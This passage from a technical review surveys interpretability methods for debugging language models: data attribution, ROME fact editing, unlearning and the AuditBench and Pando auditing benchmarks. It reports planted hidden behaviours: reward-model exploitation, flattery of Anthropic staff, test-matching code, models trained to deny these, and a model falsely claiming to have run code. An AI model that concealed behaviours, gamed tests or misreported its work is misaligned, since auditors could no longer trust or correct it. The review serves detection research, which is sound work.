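Speed is another reason to try something simpler. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 training examples with influence functions took 1,161 seconds, while measuring how strongly each one activated a direction for an unwanted trait, such as "evil", took 57 seconds. The direction also represents the trait in general, whereas scoring against a single test case can favour training examples that merely share its wording. *Concept Influence* reports that the faster method gave the best results on a real set of conversations. A model trained on the "safest" 5% of the data was as capable as one trained on all of it, and scored much lower for evil.

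### Deleting the suspects and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri describe the most complete repair of a language model in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The bug arose on its own in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

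Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed the change and averaged the difference in activations between the complying and refusing responses. They then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected responses differed in the same way. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggests that many labels were reversed. The team changed the data in three ways and retrained the model each time.

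| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the responses | 84% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs did not harm the model's mathematics or instruction-following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. Swapping them slightly lowered its mathematics score. A gradient-based influence method and a language model that rated the responses for toxicity both reduced the bug less, although they did better when the team removed only a few pairs. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, $320 with the gradient-based one and $500 with the language model.

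Few engineers outside the organisation that trained a model could attempt this, because most developers keep their preference data and intermediate model versions private. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, publishes both. The bug may not be unusual, as Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found that preference training on two other open datasets also weakened models' resistance to certain harmful requests.

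Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's training. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of the 25,000 training documents that various methods ranked highest, then retrained. This was clearly better than removing documents at random only for refusals. About 0.2% of the documents told someone that their feelings or concerns were valid, but the model kept telling users this after the researchers removed 10% of the data. Even deleting every bold marker from the training documents did not make the model use less bold type.

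Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned many of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any conversation data would bring them out. Models trained only on coding problems showed them too, though some of the habits were weaker and refusals did not increase. If this is right, an engineer who examines only the last stage of training may find examples that match the behaviour but did not cause it.

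The methods did work on a planted bug. Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed the 6,000 examples each method ranked highest and retrained.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
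|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shifts in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True labels (oracle) | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Influence functions barely beat random removal, while a language model that read the examples did as well as the oracle. Reading the examples is hard to beat whenever the bad ones are easy to recognise from their text. But the method based on shifts in activations halved the misalignment despite removing slightly fewer bad examples than influence functions did, so some bad examples may contribute more to misalignment than others.

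In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models entirely on bad career advice, and about 45% of the resulting answers were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples that influence functions ranked as most influential lowered this to about 40%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed it, and removing the 20% that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. However, the classifier did about as well as influence functions when half of the advice was good. Influence scores therefore seem most useful for ranking examples that all look equally bad. They also worked best on the model used to calculate them, so an engineer can't fully rely on scores from a smaller, cheaper model.

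### "I hope it is correct"

Engineers can also search the training data for strange patterns before they have an error to trace. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. They fed a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which SAE features each text activated. The SAE had 65,536 features, most with a short description, so this in effect labelled every text with thousands of concepts. They then looked for features that often occurred together even though their descriptions had little in common.

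Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The team read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the model that wrote the training data had been instructed to include as part of the format. A language model that read the same data in batches to look for odd correlations did not find this pattern.

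The team tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five features of the original prompts. Tulu-3 used the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes did so even in coding problems, which suggests it had partly learned to associate the sentence with the form of the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained from the same base model, never used the sentence.

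Here the explanation helped people notice a bug and find a plausible source. The obvious repair is to delete the sentence from the training data and retrain, but Jiang and colleagues do not report trying this. Rosser and Lee's experience with bold type is a reason to check that the repair works. The sentence is harmless, but faults in training data can have more serious effects. For example, malformed data caused Claude to reply in the wrong language.

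### What practitioners want to know about their data

Most research on attribution has focused on how dropping one training example would affect one prediction. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) looked at whether this is what practitioners need. They interviewed ten people who built or used machine-learning systems in fields such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. The developers usually took a standard model and spent most of their effort on data, which they saw as a major source of bugs. None of the ten had heard of training-data attribution, though several thought it could help with debugging.

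The team then surveyed 31 people who had built models. Participants used a mock-up of a debugging tool to investigate a misidentified bird and a wrong credit decision. They chose how many training examples to see, up to ten, and whether to rank the examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight.

About 64% of the choices were for seeing ten examples, and nobody chose to see just one. Participants said a group gave them a better overview and let them check their idea about the error. They disagreed on what the tool should do with the examples. Of the choices, 39% were for giving them more weight, 38% for removing them and 23% for relabelling them. The preferred action depended on what participants thought had caused the error. For example, those who suspected that the data lacked variety often wanted to collect more.

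Nguyen and colleagues sorted the answers by type of attribution. The most common type, with 26 mentions, was finding out what data the model lacked. No answer mentioned the standard question about one example and one prediction. Participants also wanted to know how a change to the data would affect the rest of the model, and some wanted to trace a group of similar errors together. These were choices in a mock-up, so they do not show which information would have led to a successful repair.

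Influence functions can help somewhat with missing data, because they can also score examples outside the training set. Agia and colleagues used them this way to choose which new demonstrations to add. But the method can only rank examples that somebody has already collected. Although the four children stood out in the hospital records, an engineer would still have had to realise that four were too few.

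## Locating a fact in a language model and editing it

Correcting a wrong fact through the training data means finding the documents behind it and retraining, which is usually too expensive for a large language model. If engineers knew from a mechanistic explanation which weights held the fact, they might be able to change only those weights instead of retraining the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using causal tracing to find a fact and a method called ROME to rewrite it.

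### Following "Seattle" through the layers

A model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" should complete it with "Seattle". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total that passes to the next layer.

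Causal tracing starts with a normal run, in which the engineer saves all the activations. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The engineer then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and runs the prompt again. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, the engineer repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue from there:

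tracing effect = (probability with the activation restored − probability with noise) ÷ (normal probability − probability with noise)

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, the activation's tracing effect would be 0.5. Repeating this measurement for every token and layer maps where the model carries the information that leads to "Seattle". Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once.

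Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the name's last token to its original value recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

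### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one MLP in the region that tracing identifies. It treats a weight matrix *W* in that MLP as a memory. The MLP turns the subject into a list of numbers *k*, called the key, and *W* turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which is added to the running total.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key *k*\* by averaging over 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer without changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Last, it alters *W* so that the key produces the new value. After the edit, the value for any key *k* is

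new value = *Wk* + *s*(*k*) × (*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *s*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k* ÷ (*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*\*

*C*, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. For the Space Needle, *s* is 1, so the new value is exactly *v*\*. For a subject whose key has little in common with *k*\*, *s* is close to 0 and the value hardly changes.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, which the model could not already have learned as facts. The table gives percentages for 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means further training one layer on the new statement.

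| Method | New answer more likely than the old | Same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Of these methods, only ROME made the change hold across new wordings without damaging many neighbouring facts. But it edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark.

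A single edit occasionally ruins the whole model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure with *KnowledgeDebugger*, a program for inspecting edits. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose fiftyfold. Earlier work had found that this can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator of *s*(*k*) then becomes very small, which makes the change to *W* very large.

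These tests show that ROME works, but not that tracing helped. To test that, researchers have to compare the same edit at different layers. Meng and colleagues did this and found that edits carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, in the middle region that tracing had highlighted. They took this as confirmation, but both results were averages over many facts.

### 652 facts, nine layers

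Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that it places in layer 6 should be easier to change there than a fact it places in layer 18. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The team nevertheless applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and measured

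edit success = (probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The team then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each kind of information explained.

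| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing result adds only 0.1 percentage points. This comparison is slightly biased against tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer.

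But tracing did hardly any better when the choice of layer left more of the variation in editing success to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. They also tested other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success in an artificial task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for a second way of locating facts.

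### How an edit can work somewhere else

The running total helps to explain this. Suppose tracing correctly finds that layers 16 to 20 supply the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle. An edit at layer 6 can still add a signal for "Paris" that is too strong for the later layers to overcome. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. They point out a difficulty with this hypothesis, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

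An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of an override. They asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born and converted the running total into likely next words after each layer. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely next word at layer 24. The edited model gave the new answer but apparently did not retrieve it the way the original model retrieved the old one.

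If edits can succeed in many places, a successful edit is also weak evidence that researchers have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* with a model that has 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention parts. An established method had picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. Adding a simple direction to those heads' activations made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training without restricting the edit to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

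### What tracing is still good for

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where a change will have the right effect. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Orgad and colleagues count ROME among the concrete, validated uses of research on models' internals, but they think such targeted fixes are not yet fully practical in general.

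Tracing might therefore help someone design an editing method without helping an engineer apply it to a particular fact. Some researchers now apply these methods without tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements at the software's default layer. Others still use tracing to choose layers, as in *Moir* (2026).

There may be little to gain from choosing a layer for each fact anyway. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer in three models to find its best layer, then compared the results with using one fixed layer for all facts. On the false statements that Meng and colleagues had compiled, the fixed layer reached 98.7% accuracy on GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for each fact's own best layer. The gap was larger on WikiBio, another dataset, but tracing did worse still:

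| Choice of layer, WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best fixed layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

Datta and colleagues chose the layers in the first two rows with hindsight, using the test results. However, a fixed layer chosen on a separate dataset also worked well on new facts. They also found a way to choose this layer with less computation, using gradients for both the old and new answers to estimate how suitable each layer is. This method worked better than tracing, perhaps because tracing doesn't use the answer the engineer wants to insert.

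How well tracing identifies the best layers to edit also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect at each layer correlated almost perfectly with editing success (0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits also worked in many layers where tracing effects were weak. An engineer would have to test edits at several layers to find out whether tracing works for their model, and those tests would make the tracing unnecessary.

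The wording of the prompt can also change the result. When Benz and colleagues used three different sentences to trace the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. Tracing therefore doesn't give an engineer a single layer at which to correct the fact for every wording.

### Erasing a fact is harder than overriding it

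Where a fact is stored may matter more for unlearning, which means removing information, such as someone's phone number, so that nobody can recover it. Hase and colleagues' erasure task measured only whether the model stopped giving the answer, which can happen even when the model's weights still contain it.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a test called *LACUNA* in which the location of the information to be removed is known. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to try to remove the details of half of the groups. They measured precision as the probability that a method's changes pointed more strongly to a randomly chosen weight that held the information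 than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. An oracle version of a simpler method, which was given the true location of the information, scored 0.915. Both almost stopped the model from revealing the addresses, but the oracle version did less harm to the model's general abilities. The team then trained the edited models briefly on other people's details and asked for the deleted addresses up to 200 times. The model edited with the oracle version leaked the fewest addresses, while those edited with two methods that try to locate information before removing it leaked many. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle version did.

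The result suggests that a correct location can lead to a better repair, but Boglioni and colleagues had forced the information into known weights. They acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store it in such a confined set of weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that successful unlearning did not require changing one particular set of weights. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that researchers accurately identified where they had inserted information, but the location did not predict which intervention would work better. The best intervention varied with the type of information and the unlearning method.

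Other ways of locating facts may be more useful than tracing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Tracing identifies any component with a strong effect on the answer, which can include components that merely extract a fact after the model has retrieved it. If an engineer edits only those, the fact remains in the activations, and someone may find another way to get it out. The team instead edited the MLPs that look the fact up. These edits were more reliable when the questions or answer formats changed, were harder to reverse by retraining the model on the fact, and had fewer side effects than the alternatives. For facts about sport, though, the team relied partly on earlier manual research to identify the right MLPs, which an engineer with a new bug would not have.

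Side effects also depend on how closely the unwanted knowledge is tied to the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to models that differed in how much structure their representations shared. With all three, models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) stress in *FaithUn* that unlearning can also remove too little, deleting the target fact but leaving connected facts that should have gone with it. An engineer therefore has to test both the related facts that should stay and those that should go, and a map of where the target fact is stored does not list them.

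### What the MIB benchmark measures

Researchers now have a standard test for locating things inside language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two parts. The first asks for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for how a model does a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The benchmark disrupts everything outside the circuit and computes

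faithfulness = (performance of the circuit − performance with everything disrupted) ÷ (performance of the full model − performance with everything disrupted)

Performance means how strongly the model prefers the right answer to an alternative. The benchmark repeats the calculation for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures how far the results are from 1 overall. On the Mary and John task in a small GPT-2 model, random circuits were off by 0.75, and circuits found by one of the best methods were off by 0.03. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1, circuits found by the same method were off by 0.22.

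The second part tests whether a method can find a single variable, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. The researchers take the supposed "carry" signal from a sum that needs no carrying, such as 30 + 47, and insert it while the model adds 17 and 25. If they have found the right signal, the answer should change from 42 to 32. No method did well on this example. Across the tasks, the best method learned its directions from examples of the variable, and SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in an activation.

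The faithfulness formula looks much like the repair score for reinforcement learning agents, but it measures how well a circuit reproduces what the model already does, so a method can score well without improving the model. Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to show which methods locate things best "regardless of downstream application", and they leave model editing to other benchmarks. In the second part, they also remove every example that the model gets wrong. They suggest that later versions could explain failures too, which an engineer would need to do first to fix a bug.

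## Finding behaviour hidden in language models

The MIB benchmark tests whether a method can locate a computation that researchers already know about, but an engineer checking a new language model often doesn't know what to look for. The model may have learned during training to flatter people or to favour one country's interests, and may deny this when asked. Researchers have therefore planted such behaviours in models and measured whether people or AI agents could find them.

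In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran such a search as a game between teams. The teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Anthropic trained the model on documents describing 52 errors, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. Three of the four teams discovered this objective, and only those three had access to the training data.

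A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so Anthropic later had AI agents investigate the same model by questioning it and studying it with tools. A single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Testing on a single model cannot show which tools are generally useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Another writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution.

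The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained half of the models to imitate answers from which it had removed any admission. It trained the other half with a tougher method called KTO, which also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Planting fourteen behaviours in two ways, and concealing each in two ways, produced 56 models.

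The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if a language model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. The team tested 13 tool configurations, running each 16 times on every model.

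The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported about 37%, but later found a fault in some of the models' training data and repeated all the experiments. Chat was enough for behaviours such as flattery, which appear in ordinary conversation, but worked much less well for behaviours that appear only in particular circumstances.

### More prompts or a look inside

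Some tools let the agent prompt the model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of its own reply, and with text completion it continues text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to conceal something when answering as an assistant may reveal it in these settings.

On their own, these tools did not help. The agent did much better when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all and returned the results.

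| Tool added to chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

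Five of the configurations used the model's internals. The logit lens converts the running total at one layer into likely next words, as Benz and colleagues did with Elon Musk's birthplace. The SAE tool listed the features most active on 50 standard prompts. Anthropic's *activation oracles* are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. Two steering tools showed the agent a normal answer next to a steered one. One added a direction for honesty, and the other added a direction computed from answers that began with the opening words of a confession.

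These tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had not been trained with KTO. On those models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Activation oracles and confession steering worked best, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAE features and the logit lens added little on any type of model, and honesty steering made the agent worse overall. For models trained with KTO, the internal tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

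The generated prompts also worked mainly on models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An engineer who tested a tool only on the easy models would have far too much confidence in it.

The comparison somewhat favours the prompting tools. The agent could request as many batches of new prompts as it liked and suggest what they should cover, whereas the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools always returned results for the same 50 prompts. The wider search may therefore explain some of the difference.

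### When a clue doesn't lead to a diagnosis

SAE features did help with a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. The listed features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI in particular. But the agent found the right answer in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompt-generating tools.

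User sampling with generated prompts helped the agent investigate the model that praised Anthropic researchers, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted the behaviour. None of the internal tools helped with this model.

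Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A language model that was told the hidden behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether it would point an investigator towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use a good tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Text completion with generated prompts reliably revealed some behaviours that turned up in only about 15% of runs when the agent had to write the prompts itself. When agents used prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway.

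Tools can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. About half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. Petri did help the agent find one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, raising success from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But with a model that put animal welfare first, success fell from 60 runs to 37.

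The remaining reason is that it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. For the model that wrote code to match the tests, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. Someone who knows the behaviour will see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check whether the model's solutions worked only on the test cases. The data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 had a similar problem.

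Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available even when they ran the study, so a current agent could probably succeed more often with the same tools.

### Newer tools on the same models

One way to narrow the gap is to give the agent a description in words instead of a list of features to interpret. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter to produce the right description when added to any of them. The adapter also worked on models that weren't used to train it. AuditBench's own agent succeeded in 59% of investigations with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the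 best earlier tool that used internals. The comparison figures seem to come from the benchmark before its training data were corrected. Since text completion with generated prompts now reaches 58.0%, the adapter's real advantage may be very small.

The adapter also raises many false alarms, tending to report behaviours it learned to describe even when a model has none of them. On a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, it revealed 16 of the 52 ways of exploiting reward models, compared with two without the adapter. But it never stated the objective behind them, so an engineer would learn about individual behaviours but not their common cause.

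In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) made such adapters more reliable by averaging the weights of pairs of training models to create more training examples with little extra computation. On the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, this raised the share of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. They did not test whether the improved descriptions would help an agent.

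Honesty steering was the worst tool in the original study, but a newer version has done very well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes this version, which uses new examples to find the honesty direction and applies it differently. On the models trained on documents, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs with the new version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. A poor result on AuditBench may therefore reflect a tool's implementation more than the limits of the general method. There is no evidence yet that the new version works on models trained on conversations, where most tools have done poorly.

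Other methods examine the weights that changed when the behaviour was planted. *LoRAcles* describes language models that read these changes and answer questions about them, with the best results on AuditBench at the time. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the main direction of change in each weight matrix, which isolates the planted behaviour. Doing so helped greatly with models trained on documents but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. A method that compares only the outputs of the original and altered models did as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to put activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words.

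An engineer who already suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by training the model on examples of that behaviour while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. If the behaviour is already there, the model should learn it more easily. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this method to distinguish seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, although they had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviours.

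The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's weights on examples of this, the model showed the behaviour 64% as strongly as when they trained all the weights. The figure was zero for two behaviours that the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. Like a TCAV score, the method can only confirm behaviours that engineers already suspect. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with simpler methods in a realistic audit.

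### Which cars would the model buy?

Many of these tools work by getting a model to produce text, and on AuditBench the agent can ask as many questions as its budget allows. When a tool helps, it is therefore hard to tell whether it has revealed something about the model's internals or just prompted a more informative answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls both how many answers the agent sees and whether the model's own explanations are true.

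Pando consists of 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, for example whether to buy a car. The model reads ten facts about the car, such as its brand, colour, price and condition, and the rule depends on between one and four of them. Suppose the rule is to buy any used car. The team trained three kinds of model:

| Training | Answer for a used BMW with all-wheel drive |
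|---|---|
| No explanation | "Yes" |
| True explanation | "Yes, because condition = Used" |
| False explanation | "Yes, because drivetrain = AWD" |

The false explanations describe a rule that uses none of the facts in the real one, so believing them is worse than ignoring them.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten cars with the model's decisions and, in most tests, one tool's output for the same cars. It wrote down its guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of the model's decisions on those 90 cars that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. Always choosing the more common answer among the ten examples would score about 48%.

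The table shows the average scores for car purchases and two similar tasks, choosing films and spotting policy violations.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
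| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave true explanations of their behaviour, prompting for those explanations worked better than any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points. The other internal tools did not reliably help.

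The gradient tool applies the simplest heat-map method to words instead of pixels. It measures how each word affects the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up the results for each fact about the car. RelP changes how the calculation passes back through the network. For a used white BMW from 2016, priced at $37,259, RelP gave the car's condition 7.85 points, its price 6.82, its year 4.80 and its colour 0.91. Condition, the right answer, came first by only about one point, so it helps to see the scores for ten cars.

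For the same BMW, one SAE tool returned many features, including ones for the BMW brand, vehicle safety and the condition of items. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. The same confusion arose with the skin-cancer classifier, which encoded an artefact without using it.

Zhong and colleagues measured how common this was. For the five facts that have two possible values, such as new or used, they calculated how much of the variation in importance scores each factor explained. Whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained 55.5% of the variation for RelP, 19.0% for plain gradients and only 2.3% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 46.8% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored, so "price" might always score higher than "colour". Weighting the SAE features by their gradients removed most of this bias,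 but the scores still contained almost no information about the rule.

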